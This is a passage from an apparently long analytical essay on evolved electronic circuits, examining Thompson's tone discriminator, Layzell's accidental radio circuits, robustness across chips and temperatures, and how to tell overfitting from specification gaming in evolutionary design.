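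Rowhammer, which Dullien lists as a hardware source of weird states, is the closest physical parallel to Thompson's circuit. In vulnerable memory chips, heavy use of some cells can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring cells and change the bits stored there. The grey cells in Thompson's circuit also influenced their neighbours without a wired connection. Attackers have exploited such bit flips, although many experts had doubted that this was possible.

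Rowhammer, however, breaks the guarantee that a memory chip will keep a bit until something writes a new one, and security policies depend on that guarantee. Thompson made no comparable guarantee about his cells, and no second party had secrets on the chip. If two companies had shared the chip under a rule that no signal could pass between their halves, a grey cell's influence across the boundary would have broken the rule, even though the physics would have been the same.

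### Whether the radio circuits broke isolation

One reply to the argument from the self-oscillating circuits is that those circuits used unexpected properties of their own parts, while the radio circuits used equipment outside the circuit. On this view, the radio circuits broke the assumption of isolation, which is that a circuit should respond only to its intended inputs and power supply.

Engineers do assume this. Bird and Layzell include it in a table that contrasts engineering, which "insulates subsystems and minimises unforeseen side effects", with tinkering, which combines systems or puts them to new uses. They note that experimenters simulate only the parts of the environment they consider relevant. Someone has to isolate a real motherboard, but a simulated one would have been isolated automatically, since nobody would have thought to simulate the other computers in the room.

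The difference described in the reply is real, but it depends on where one draws the boundary. The tone discriminator also broke isolation, on a smaller scale, because its grey cells affected parts of the circuit that they had no wired path to. If isolation between cells is only a convention, anyone who makes this reply needs to explain why isolation between the board and the room is more than that.

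Some of Layzell's other circuits were not isolated from outside equipment either. In earlier experiments, he found circuits that used the bench oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts, through its 10-million-ohm impedance. Even with 5 volts across it, this path would carry only half a microamp, yet the circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. They worked in a SPICE simulation once it included a resistance to represent the oscilloscope. A single resistor could have replaced the oscilloscope, whereas replacing the computers that the radio circuits relied on would have required an oscillator to supply the signal.

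Some of the evolved oscillators were also not well isolated from their surroundings. They stopped when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains, which Bird and Layzell attribute to tiny disturbances in the voltage supply. The circuits worked again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, so the iron could disturb their oscillation but was not its source.

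The radio circuits therefore differ from the others in which part of the task their surroundings performed. Depending on an outside signal is often acceptable, as in a radio-controlled clock that takes the time from a distant transmitter. It is a fault in an oscillator only because the stated task requires the circuit to generate its own signal. Layzell did not make isolation a rule of the experiment, except by excluding mains hum from the frequency bonus.

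## Whether the circuit works when conditions change

The radio circuits apparently needed a computer in the room, and some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron. These cases suggest a third criterion for telling a legitimate solution from an exploit, which is whether the circuit still works after changes that should not matter. An experimenter can test this by making such a change and measuring the circuit again.

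It is hard to decide which changes a circuit should tolerate. A commercial component has a data sheet listing the temperatures and supply voltages at which it must work. The two Sussex tasks had no such list. Thompson specified two tones and two voltages, and Layzell specified a frequency, but neither specified the temperatures, chips or transistors with which the circuit had to work.

### Heat, cold and a different part of the chip

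During the weeks of Thompson's run, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31.2 °C. The final circuit worked perfectly over that ten-degree range. To test it outside the range, Thompson heated the case to 43.0 °C by placing a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

In the heat, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time instead of staying at 5. In the cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time instead of staying at 0. Heat had raised the circuit's cut-off frequency and cold had lowered it, until it began to interfere with one of the test tones. Thompson was not surprised, because the circuit's only time reference is the natural behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all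 vary with temperature. He thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it" than to work over the temperature range it had met during evolution.

The size of the shift is more surprising, and it may be a clue to the unexplained timing mechanism. At 31.2 °C the output was steadily high from 4.5 kHz upwards. At 43.0 °C it was not quite steady even at 10.4 kHz, so this edge moved by a factor of at least 2.3 in 11.8 degrees, or about 7% per degree. In the cold, the other edge fell from 1.6 kHz to below 1.04 kHz, or nearly 6% per degree. Ordinary resistances, capacitances and gate delays usually change by well under 1% per degree. Leakage currents in silicon change much faster, doubling every ten degrees by a common rule of thumb, which is also about 7% per degree.

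This fits the guess that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges through a leakage path during each pulse. That would happen faster in a warmer chip, so the circuit would mistake shorter pulses for long ones, which is the error Thompson saw. The match is rough because his figures give only the minimum size of each shift.

Thompson thought the outstanding problem with letting evolution use the hardware freely was that circuits could become too closely tailored to the conditions of the run. Delays and capacitances differ slightly from place to place, even on one chip, so he loaded the final population of fifty circuits into another ten-by-ten region of the same chip and measured them there.

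The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%. The score is roughly the gap between two average voltages, so that gap must have shrunk from about 5 volts to about 4.65. An output that was always right for one tone and wrong 7% of the time for the other would produce this drop. That is a fault in a part that should hold a steady level, but the circuit could still tell the tones apart.

Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region. The fifty strings were close relatives by then, so a few changed bits apparently made up for the difference in the silicon. Thompson let evolution continue there, and it restored perfect performance within 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing, compared with at least two weeks for the original run. When he moved the new population back to the old region, its best member also lost fitness, but another member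 worked perfectly.

### Did it work on only one chip?

In his 1996 paper, Thompson asked whether the configuration would surely stop working on another, nominally identical chip, whose delays and capacitances would be slightly different. However, the test he then described was a move within a single chip, which the population survived rather well. His question may be the source of the common claim that the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved.

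By 1999 Thompson and Layzell had tried the circuit on another chip of the same type and found that it performed worse. They gave no figure, so the loss could have been close to 7% or much larger. The blog post *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007) fairly says that the final program "did not work reliably" on other chips of the same type. The claim that it worked on only one chip goes further than the evidence. It also leaves out that the run produced a whole population of circuits that could adapt to a new chip in hours.

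The results of a more recent experiment are closer to the legend. Whitley and colleagues loaded their evolved pulse oscillator, whose irregular pulses had added up to the right count, onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output. The third gave a stronger signal at 30 ± 5 kHz, although the target was probably 1 kHz.

They also tested the oscillator on its original chip at other temperatures. When they heated the chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. The usual behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the output took several minutes to appear, by which time the chip had nearly warmed to its normal operating temperature.

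These results are much worse than Thompson's, but the tests were also harsher, and the oscillator was unstable even in the conditions where it evolved. The length of the runs may also matter. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate and one second to count its pulses. If they used fifty candidates, as in their first experiment, 100 generations would have taken a little over six hours. Room temperature may hardly change in that time, whereas Thompson's population was exposed to two or three weeks of temperature changes.

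### How much a hand-designed circuit varies

Changing the chip also affects circuits that people design. Before their evolutionary runs, Whitley and colleagues designed an oscillator by hand, linking all the logic blocks in the chip's central column so that each triggered the next. They loaded the same configuration onto four chips of the same model, in a room at 20 °C and 45% humidity. The frequencies were 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%.

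Layzell counted an oscillator as successful if it came within 1% of its target frequency. If an engineer had tuned the hand-made oscillator to its target on the chip where it ran at 9.503 MHz, it would have passed on only one of the other three chips, the one where it ran at 9.538 MHz. So if every circuit whose frequency depends on the chip counted as an exploit, this simple, fully understood design would count as one too.

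The hand-made oscillator also has an advantage over many evolved circuits because its signal passes through 96 blocks, so random differences between blocks largely cancel. If the blocks' delays vary independently, the relative variation of the total delay is smaller than that of a single block by a factor of $\sqrt{96}$, or about ten. A spread of 6% therefore suggests that some chips were faster than others as a whole. The correct output of Thompson's circuit depends on a few sensitive delays along particular paths, so the effect of an unusually slow cell isn't averaged out.

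Whitley and colleagues used a modern chip, so their 6% figure does not apply directly to circuits from the 1990s. But it shows that an evolved circuit is fairly compared with an ordinary design under the same change, not with a circuit that never varies.

### Transistors, an oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Layzell's self-oscillating circuits varied more than this. Bird and Layzell report that replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. A change of that size would move a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. At either frequency, a steady 100-millivolt signal would score about 2.2 under the fitness function instead of 3.1, which is below the hypothetical received signal's score of 2.88.

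This is a serious weakness in a circuit meant for precise timing, though the circuit still oscillates. It is also expected in an oscillator without timing capacitors, because transistors of the same type can differ widely in how much they amplify.

Some circuits needed the laboratory oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts. A single resistor could have replaced the oscilloscope, so this dependence was easy to fix, though it looks worse because a measuring instrument is not supposed to be part of what it measures.

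Unplugging the soldering iron stopped the oscillation despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. Reloading the circuit restored the oscillation, but only if the computer set the programmable switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a charge in the right place, which only the original order produced.

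A pendulum clock has a similar weakness. It runs for days once someone sets the pendulum swinging, but if someone stops the pendulum, the clock stays stopped until someone pushes it again. The evolved circuit probably also had a quiet state and an oscillating one. The order of the switches started the oscillation, and the disturbance from the iron returned the circuit to the quiet state.

The computer probably set the switches in the same order in every test. If so, relying on that order did not lower a circuit's score. Selection can remove a circuit's dependence on a condition only if that condition varies between tests or between generations, as the temperature did in Thompson's run.

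### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson argued in his original paper that if circuits become robust to whatever varies while they evolve, the experimenter should vary everything a finished circuit ought to tolerate. He planned to use about ten chips of the same type, chosen from separate manufacturing batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would cover the permitted range. A candidate circuit's score would depend on how well it did under all these conditions. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

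Thompson saw good reason to think that the search could find general solutions more easily than specialised ones if the experimenter set it up properly. He did not promise success, because ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions.

Thompson named the apparatus the Evolvatron. Whitley and colleagues trace the name to his *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and describe the apparatus as an artificial environment that exposes candidate circuits to a range of controlled pressures. Thompson and Layzell followed with an experiment, reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (2009), a student report by Silva and Floriano from the University of São Paulo, gives a detailed second-hand account of the experiment.

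By their account, the task was again to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz in a hundred cells of the same type of Xilinx chip. This time, every candidate ran on four chips that differed in manufacturing source, interface, temperature and power supply, and each chip used a different region of its array. For chip $c$, with $i_t^c$ as the integrator reading for tone $t$ and $T$ as the number of tones, the experimenters calculated

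$$E_c=\frac{1}{2T}\left|\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t^c-\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t^c\right|-P_c,\qquad \text{fitness}=\min(E_1,E_2,E_3,E_4).$$

The first part of $E_c$ is the gap between the average outputs for the two tones, a measure Thompson had used earlier. $P_c$ is a penalty for unsteady output. A counter recorded how often the output fell from high to low during each tone, and every fall after the first added to the penalty. The penalty's weight started at zero, so circuits with unsteady output could still make progress early on.

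The important change is scoring each circuit by its lowest result across the chips. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.7, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0. A circuit therefore can't raise its score by improving only on chips where it already does well.

The search was simpler than the one in 1996. It kept a single parent and made each new variant with three mutations. Each mutation picked a random switch in a random cell and changed which input the switch selected.

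The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change in its output, and it still worked at −50 °C. Its one weakness was that it took several cycles of the input, instead of half a cycle, to respond to a change of tone. It also worked with clean binary signals and no fine adjustment in PSPICE, the simulation program that had failed to reproduce the original discriminator. The simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the real circuit.

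Silva and Floriano's account of the mechanism is also much more definite than anything known about the first circuit's timing. Three cells form an oscillator. For one tone, it changes state an odd number of times and ends in the opposite state, while for the other it ends in the state where it started. On its own, the oscillator would produce an output that alternates with every cycle for one tone and stays constant for the other. The remaining cells correct the alternation by delaying the signal that returns to the oscillator.

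This is the best evidence that evolution can produce a robust tone discriminator, but it does not show that the original one could have been made robust. Thompson and Layzell also gave the new circuit a clock, a 6 MHz signal from a quartz crystal outside the chips. Each cell could use or ignore it, so the design did not have to follow the rules of synchronous logic. But half a cycle of the slow tone lasts 3,000 ticks of the clock and half a cycle of the fast tone only 300, and Thompson had said in 1996 that a clock would make the task trivially easy.

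A crystal's frequency barely changes with temperature, so a circuit that takes its timing from one need not rely much on the temperature-dependent physics inside the chip. The experiment changed both the number of test conditions and the timing source, so it can't show how much of the robustness came from each. A run with four chips and no clock, or with one chip and a clock, would help separate the two effects.

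Requiring a circuit to behave the same way on every chip restricts the physics it can use. If a property differs greatly between chips, a circuit that has to work on all of them cannot use it to set its timing unless the circuit somehow compensates. It can still use the physics that all the chips share, including their behaviour as logic gates, which the manufacturer has worked hard to make uniform. Selection across several chips may therefore lead back towards digital designs without anyone imposing a digital rule. Thompson hoped to keep the efficiency of free evolution and add robustness, but it is unclear how compatible the two are.

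Later work has mainly tried to repeat the original kind of experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a new tone discriminator evolved on a Lattice iCE40, the family of chips that Whitley and colleagues used. Its method allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches, which would make it faster to test each candidate under many conditions. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version of the task, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, in a physical material instead of a logic chip. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator. So the experiment can be repeated on quite different hardware, even if a particular evolved circuit does not transfer well between chips.

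### Changes that are supposed to matter

Some engineers want a circuit to behave differently on every chip. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns the accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint that identifies each one. In *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016), chips with the same configuration produced fingerprints that differed in 29.7% of their bits on average, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated fingerprints. On a single chip, the noise in the fingerprint was between 1% and 1.6%, and it did not change significantly between 5 and 60 °C.

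A physical unclonable function (PUF) used to identify chips should produce a different output on each chip, but a given chip's output should stay the same when the temperature changes. A PUF that produced the same output on every chip would pass a test of robustness to chip swaps but would be useless for identifying them.

*Hybrid Boolean Networks as Physically Unclonable Functions* (2019) uses a network of unclocked gates for the same purpose. Each node outputs the exclusive-or of three inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network runs freely once a reset signal ends. The tests compare each chip's responses at various temperatures with its own responses at 20 °C. Similar unclocked feedback made Thompson's circuit sensitive to its silicon, and here the designers want some of that sensitivity.

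Tuning a circuit to one chip can be useful in more ordinary products too. Whitley and colleagues cite work by Takahashi and colleagues, who used evolution after manufacture to correct clock signals that reached different parts of a chip at the wrong times. Each chip has its own timing errors, so a correction that works on one may not work on another.

The magazine Tech Briefs describes a similar approach to temperature. An AND gate evolved at 27 °C gave a false response that grew as its temperature rose to 180 °C. The researchers then evolved a new AND gate for 180 °C. To cover a wide temperature range, they planned to evolve several circuits, each covering only a small part of it. A device that switched between these circuits could be robust over the whole range.

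A circuit's job has to determine which changes should not affect it. Thompson's statement of the task included no such changes, but some follow from his purpose. He wanted to make free evolution practical for engineering, and he accepted that this required circuits that work on other chips and at other temperatures. By that standard, the discriminator was an incomplete success, and he described it in much the same way.

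### The comparison with organisms

Bird and Layzell answer the charge of fragility by arguing that many organisms depend just as much on particular conditions. Efficient specialists can do well in an environment that varies little, and general solutions appear only in organisms whose environments vary a lot. A circuit that always evolves on the same bench, with the same transistors and instruments, is like such a specialist.

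This explanation is convincing, and Thompson's temperature results support it. The discriminator worked perfectly across the ten-degree range that its ancestors had been exposed to and began to fail outside it. The comparison also weakens the case for treating fragility as evidence of cheating. Nothing in the search favoured a general solution over a specialised one that scored equally well, because the search had no information about other chips or rooms.

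The reply is less convincing as a defence of the circuits themselves. A fish that can live in only one lake is successful as long as it stays there, but an oscillator that works only on Layzell's bench is useful only for study. Whitley and colleagues note that evolution in simulation is more common than evolution on hardware because industry needs designs that it can manufacture and reproduce on any device. The reply also applies only to circuits that do their job in a narrow range of conditions. The self-oscillating circuits do, but the radio circuits were weak and unsteady even on the bench where they evolved.

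Robustness is also hard to guarantee in advance because nobody knows which features of the room a circuit will use until it has evolved. Bird and Layzell cite the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that there are infinitely many ways to divide the world into niches, and that only the presence of an organism shows which divisions are real niches. They say the same of the signals in an environment.

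Thompson's ten chips would have differed in silicon, temperature and voltage because he already knew that these mattered. If all ten chips had been in one laboratory, a circuit could still have relied on anything they shared, such as an instrument attached to each chip or a fixed order for setting switches. Some shared conditions, such as the presence of a soldering iron, would have been hard to anticipate.

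### Overfitting and gaming

Overfitting is a useful name for what happened to the discriminator. In statistics and machine learning, it means fitting a model so closely to the available data that it does worse on new data. Here the test conditions correspond to the available data. Overfitting and specification gaming both produce a high score that misleads the experimenter, but in different ways.

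Let $S(c,e)$ be the score of circuit $c$ under conditions $e$, let $J(c,e)$ measure how well it does the stated task under those conditions, and let $e_0$ be the test conditions. A circuit is a case of specification gaming if $S(c,e_0)$ is high but $J(c,e_0)$ is low, because the score is then misleading even during the test. A circuit overfits if $S(c,e_0)$ and $J(c,e_0)$ are both high but $J(c,e_1)$ is low under other conditions $e_1$ in which it ought to work, so the score is accurate for the test and the mistake is to assume that it applies elsewhere.

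Whether a circuit is robust is independent of whether it is an exploit, as Thompson's copying circuits illustrate. A circuit that connects its input straight to its output should do so on any chip and at any reasonable temperature. It would still get its small unearned score as long as the same integrator measured it. It was probably the most robust design in the experiment, even though it did none of the task. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block would presumably also do so in any laboratory.

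| Circuit | Did the task under test conditions | Behaviour after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Copying circuits | No | Not tested, but a wire should be robust |
| Tone discriminator | Yes | Perfect within the temperatures it had met, somewhat worse beyond them and in other silicon |
| Self-oscillating circuits | Yes | Frequency shifted by up to 30% with new transistors; some stopped after a disturbance |
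| Radio circuits | No | Not reported for a room without computers |
| Whitley and colleagues' pulse oscillator | Right count, irregular pulses | No output on two other chips, wrong frequency on a third |
| Discriminator evolved on four chips | Yes | Worked on all four and down to −50 °C |

The definition of specification gaming can be read to include overfitting, since the intended outcome surely included a circuit that works next week or on the next chip. But that reading would also include every statistical model that does slightly worse on new data than on old, and every prototype that needs further work, and few people would call those exploits.

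The distinction also affects how to fix the problem. When the copying circuits blocked his search, Thompson had to change the formula, and testing those circuits on ten chips at ten temperatures would not have helped. To make the discriminator robust, he and Layzell kept the basic measurement and applied it under more varied conditions.

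## Whether the designers would accept the circuit

Thompson evidently did not want the copying circuits, even though they had the best scores when he changed his formula. Under the fourth criterion, which uses this kind of reaction as a test, a solution is an exploit if the experiment's designers, once they understood how it worked, would reject it as an answer to what they wanted.

This criterion is attractive because engineers often can't write down everything they want, but can recognise a wrong answer when they see one. For instance, we could decide whether a flawless relay of an outside signal would be an exploit without settling the exact meaning of "oscillator", because we would only need to know whether Layzell would have been satisfied with it.

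### Surprise and rejection

Graham-Rowe wrote that the evolving circuit had "cheated", and Sam Williams used the same word in Salon two years later. Neither attributed it to the researchers. Layzell described his reaction to Williams as "a mixture of respect and humor", like that of an adult whose child solves a common problem in an original way. This doesn't tell us whether he accepted the circuit, since he could respect a solution and still reject it.

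In a plainly favourable passage, Thompson called it "a surprising feat" that 32 cells could tell the tones apart without outside components. He called the copying circuits "useless", although a wire from input to output is hardly surprising.

| Behaviour | Did it surprise the experimenters? | Did they accept it as an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying circuits | No sign of it | No, Thompson changed the formula |
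| Tone discriminator | Yes | Yes, with a reservation about other conditions |
| Mains hum | No, Layzell expected it | No, he denied it the frequency bonus |
| Self-oscillating circuits | They hoped for the result but could not explain the mechanism | Yes, they counted ten runs as successes |
| Radio circuits | Yes | Not as oscillators |

Williams describes another strange-looking solution that its designers were happy with, an antenna from NASA's Ames Research Center. An evolutionary algorithm gave it five sharp bends and one gradual one, and it looked like a mangled paper clip. Jason Lohn, who led the group, had deliberately given the software as little knowledge of antennas as possible. NASA planned to fly the antenna on a satellite, presumably because it cared about performance rather than appearance.

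Lohn also told Williams that electrical engineers fall into two schools: those who accept any black box that does its job, and those who insist on knowing what is inside. An engineer of the second school might reject Thompson's circuit just because nobody fully understands it. But the criterion depends on what the designers would think if they did understand it, and for this circuit that is still partly a guess.

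The chip, the tone generator and the measuring equipment all sat on a single card inside a PC. If the unexplained timing came from the PC's clock, leaking in through that card, Thompson would probably have rejected the circuit, because he had deliberately withheld a clock. The later tests make the clock an unlikely source, because they found no activity inside the circuit during a pulse. If the timing instead came from a leakage current in the silicon, the circuit would have been just the kind of result he was looking for.

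### What Thompson wanted

Thompson stated at the start of his paper that he wanted the silicon's own physical behaviour "used freely". In a paper presented at a workshop in October 1995, the year before he reported the discriminator, he and his colleagues had already described artificial evolution as a way to escape the simplifying constraints that human designers need.

He also defended the result, describing the circuit as highly efficient and praising its "greater respect for the natural properties of the implementation medium". He compared the work with earlier machines that got complicated behaviour from few components by letting them interact freely, going back to the electromechanical "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in 1949. The New Electronics magazine article *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* also treats the experiment as a success, and as the first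 to show how evolution could build hardware from scratch.

Thompson's one serious reservation was that circuits could become over-specialised to the conditions of the run. His remedy was to vary those conditions rather than bring back the design rules he had lifted. He wanted circuits of this kind to work under a wider range of conditions, but he did not reject them.

The discriminator is therefore not an exploit by the fourth criterion. Someone could still say, as Irpan's complaint suggests, that it got the right answer for the wrong reasons, but those reasons would be wrong by that person's standards, not Thompson's.

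### The meaning of the 60 Hz floor

Bird and colleagues write that Layzell's aim in the oscillator experiment was to produce a precise frequency without capacitors. The 60 Hz floor in his fitness function is further evidence of what he wanted.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell contrast oscillation with mains hum when they explain the floor. Hum is itself a regular wave, so the contrast would make no sense if "oscillation" meant any regular wave at the output. They must have meant a wave that the circuit generates.

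A more modest explanation for the floor is that Layzell was just keeping mains hum, a familiar nuisance, out of his measurements. The floor depends only on a signal's frequency, not its source. It would have denied the bonus to a genuine 50 Hz oscillator but allowed a small bonus, about 0.012, for the 100 Hz ripple that mains-powered equipment often produces. So it is good evidence of what Layzell meant by oscillation, but weaker evidence that he had thought about outside signals in general.

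The way Bird and Layzell reported the results also suggests that they would not have accepted the radio circuits as oscillators. They did not include these circuits among the successful oscillators, described them under a separate heading, and nowhere in the paper suggested that anyone who needed an oscillator should use one.

### The radio as a new sensor

In their 2002 paper, Bird and Layzell mainly ask how an animal or a device can acquire a sense it did not have before. They call a sensor novel if it responds to a kind of stimulus that its owner has not previously used. Their example from biology is a bone that was once part of the gill apparatus in fish, later propped up the jaw, and in land animals came to carry sound to the inner ear.

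They argue that a simulation can't reproduce this process, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which stimuli can affect which sensors. Bird and colleagues use the Khepera, a small research robot, to explain the limitation. The standard model has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, and each can register 1,024 different values. That allows

$$1024^{16} = 2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}$$

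combinations of readings. A program could learn to respond to any of them, but none would tell the robot about a stimulus that affects neither kind of sensor. They compare the available readings and actions to the letters of an alphabet. Ordinary learning can spell new words, but it can't add a letter.

Bird and Layzell name three conditions a device must meet before selection can turn it into a novel sensor. It must be situated in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed functions, and those parts must be sensitive to a wide range of stimuli. The motherboard met all three. An open switch could serve as an input and a copper track as an aerial, although neither was there for that purpose.

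These conditions are not enough unless the device is also rewarded for using the new stimulus, as Layzell's circuits were with points. Thompson's chip roughly met the conditions too, and his circuit was sensitive enough to temperature to make a crude thermometer, but nothing in his experiment rewarded a response to temperature.

Bird and Layzell describe the radio as "epistemically autonomous", a term they take from Peter Cariani. Cariani (1998) explains that a device gains a degree of epistemic autonomy from its designer when it determines the nature of its own inputs. Suppose a machine has to sort ripe fruit from unripe, and its designer has equipped it to measure only weight and diameter. If ripeness shows only in the colour, no calculation on those measurements will help. A machine that could build itself a colour sensor would no longer depend on the designer to notice the mistake.

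This freedom is valuable, but it also makes exploits possible. Cariani observes that when feedback can alter a device's structure, its performance becomes more closely tied to the goals implicit in the criteria used to evaluate it. In Layzell's experiment, the criteria were a formula on which an amplified outside signal could score fairly well. A device that can find its own inputs may find one that solves the designer's problem or one that only improves the score, and epistemic autonomy does not make the first more likely.

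The radio is also a debatable example of a sensor. For Cariani, sensors determine which distinctions a device can make about its surroundings. A thermometer is useful because its reading changes with the temperature, but Layzell's formula rewarded an output that stayed the same. Although the radio circuits acquired a new input, they earned no points for using it to tell one radio signal from another or to detect whether a signal was present. The circuits that responded to a person's hand did make a distinction, but the formula did not reward them for it.

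### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in this way. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), demonstrated it in 1958. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) describes how it came about.

Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, who did operations research for United Steel, wanted to build machines that could adapt to disturbances their designer had not foreseen. Beer thought electronic circuits were unsuitable because someone has to specify them in detail, so he turned to living organisms. He fed iron filings to a tank of small freshwater crustaceans and used electromagnets to influence the colony, but some filings remained uneaten and eventually disrupted the colony's behaviour. He then tried *Euglena*, a single-celled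 organism that responds to light, but it tended to stop moving.

Pask used a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes. When current flows between the electrodes, threads of iron form along its path. A thread conducts better than the surrounding solution, so it draws more current, while a thread that carries no current tends to dissolve. Because the total current is limited, the threads compete for it. The experimenter rewards the system by raising this limit, which lets the threads grow more but does not specify their shape.

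Vibration, temperature, chemical changes and magnetic fields also affect the threads. If a pattern of threads happens to respond to one of these in a way that brings it more current, the pattern grows and its response can become stronger.

Beer recalled that the ear dated from a night in 1956 or 1957. He and Pask had been cutting sections out of the threads and watching the gaps close when current flowed again. Pask then suggested a harder test, making the system respond to sound to survive. They lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and Pask, watching the dish, announced that it was "growing an ear."

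This story is not very strong evidence. Beer published it more than forty years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the system. It is also unclear how the sound got from the microphone to the dish. If a wire carried the signal to the electrodes, the microphone detected the sound, and the threads responded to electricity rather than sound.

Pask's later experiments, which he described in print in 1959, are a better basis for the claim. He grew a system that responded to a 50 Hz tone and then, with more training, could tell it from a 100 Hz tone. The training took about half a day. He also grew one system that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity.

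The ear and the radio may have arisen by similar processes, but Pask wanted his dish to respond to sound and rewarded it for doing so, leaving open only how it would do it. Nobody wanted Layzell's circuits to respond to radio waves. So although the ear is a precedent for a device that builds its own sensor, it is not a precedent for accepting a sensor when the task was to build an oscillator.

### One circuit and two purposes

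An engineer who needs a 25 kHz oscillator would throw away a circuit that works as a radio, but someone studying sensors might keep it as one of the only two known examples of its kind. The same designer could give either answer depending on the purpose, since Layzell both ran the oscillator experiment and co-wrote the argument about sensors.

One solution is to count only the purpose that the designer had during the experiment. People then couldn't excuse a failure by inventing a new aim afterwards, and the radio would be rejected. But a designer can have several purposes at once. In 1998, well before the radio paper, Layzell presented the motherboard as a tool for studying the fundamentals of hardware evolution. A circuit that used the switches and tracks in an unexpected way was certainly relevant to that purpose.

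The rule works better if it refers to the purpose of the particular run. Layzell built the board to study many questions, but he ran this search to get an oscillator, and the score, the target frequency and the test of success all reflect that. The drawback is that experimenters don't always record a run's purpose so clearly, and they may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some results.

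Another reply is that accepting something for a new purpose does not imply that it served the old one well. Bird and Layzell's own example supports this. The bone in the ear is good at carrying sound, but nobody would conclude that it still makes a good gill support. Similarly, Layzell could consistently believe that the radio is an interesting sensor and a bad oscillator.

This seems right, though "reuse" is not quite the word, because there is no report that anyone used a radio circuit to sense anything. Bird told Williams that he saw the radio as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that helps people think about a problem. He and Layzell valued the circuit as an example, and engineers can learn from a failed design without wanting to use it.

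Bird and colleagues suggest that epistemically autonomous systems undermine the concept of a designer, because the experimenter steers such a system by interacting with it, much as a trainer works with an animal. If there were no designer, nobody's acceptance could decide whether the circuit counts as an exploit.

However, an animal trainer has a fairly definite idea of which behaviour deserves a reward. Pask could watch his dish and decide whether to supply more current. Layzell left that decision to a formula, which didn't take into account what he could see on his oscilloscope. If he had scored the circuits himself while watching the screen, he would presumably have given the radio circuits very few points. His judgement still had a role in the experiment, although he didn't apply it to each test.

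### Materials chosen for their physics

Researchers in several fields now deliberately use a material's physics to compute. In evolution in materio, they use an evolutionary algorithm to search for voltages or other signals that make a piece of material perform a useful computation. Physical neural networks replace some of a neural network's arithmetic with the natural response of an optical, mechanical or electronic system. In both fields, a poorly understood physical effect can be what the researchers hope to use.

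Thompson saw his own work in similar terms. He cited Carver Mead's analogue chips for neural networks, and "pulse-stream" networks that got more out of digital hardware by using its behaviour in continuous time. Researchers with such aims could hardly reject a solution because it relied on the physics of the material. They would still object, as Layzell did, if a sample of material seemed to generate a signal but was only relaying one from a laboratory computer.

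*Metasensor* (Braccini, 2025) makes the evolution of sensors an explicit aim. It proposes an extra layer between a robot's surroundings and its existing sensors. The layer takes in signals of its own, interprets them and feeds the result to the robot in a form the robot can detect. This can change the robot's behaviour without changing its controller.

In the demonstration, a simulated robot steers away from light. The metasensor has four ground sensors and shines light on the robot's two light sensors so that the robot turns away from red areas on the floor. A genetic algorithm set the weights of the small neural network that controls the light. The red areas covered about a third of the arena, but the thirty evolved versions spent a median of 53.5 steps out of 1,000 on them. Braccini's hand-programmed version averaged 77.9 steps.

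The formula for the score at step $n$ multiplies a term for speed and a term for moving in a straight line by a factor $\gamma(n)$, which the paper defines as 1 when the robot is on a forbidden red area and 0 otherwise. As printed, the formula would give the robot points only while it was on a forbidden area. This must be a misprint, since the evolved robots stayed away from those areas and Braccini says he designed the formula to reward avoiding them. A robot that scored well on the printed formula would have satisfied its specification, but nobody who had read Braccini's explanation would think he wanted that robot.

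Bird and Layzell would probably not count this as a novel sensor, because Braccini chose the four ground sensors and simulated their effects. He recognises this limitation and suggests that physical hardware might let researchers go beyond new combinations of existing parts. He credits Pask's ear and Thompson's hardware evolution as forerunners but does not mention Bird and Layzell's radio.

Braccini also argues that a designer must explicitly enable artificial sensor evolution, whereas in nature it comes "for free". The radio is a partial exception because Layzell was not trying to evolve a sensor, although he had made the radio possible by letting his circuits use components in unconventional ways.

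## Where the criteria disagree, and why

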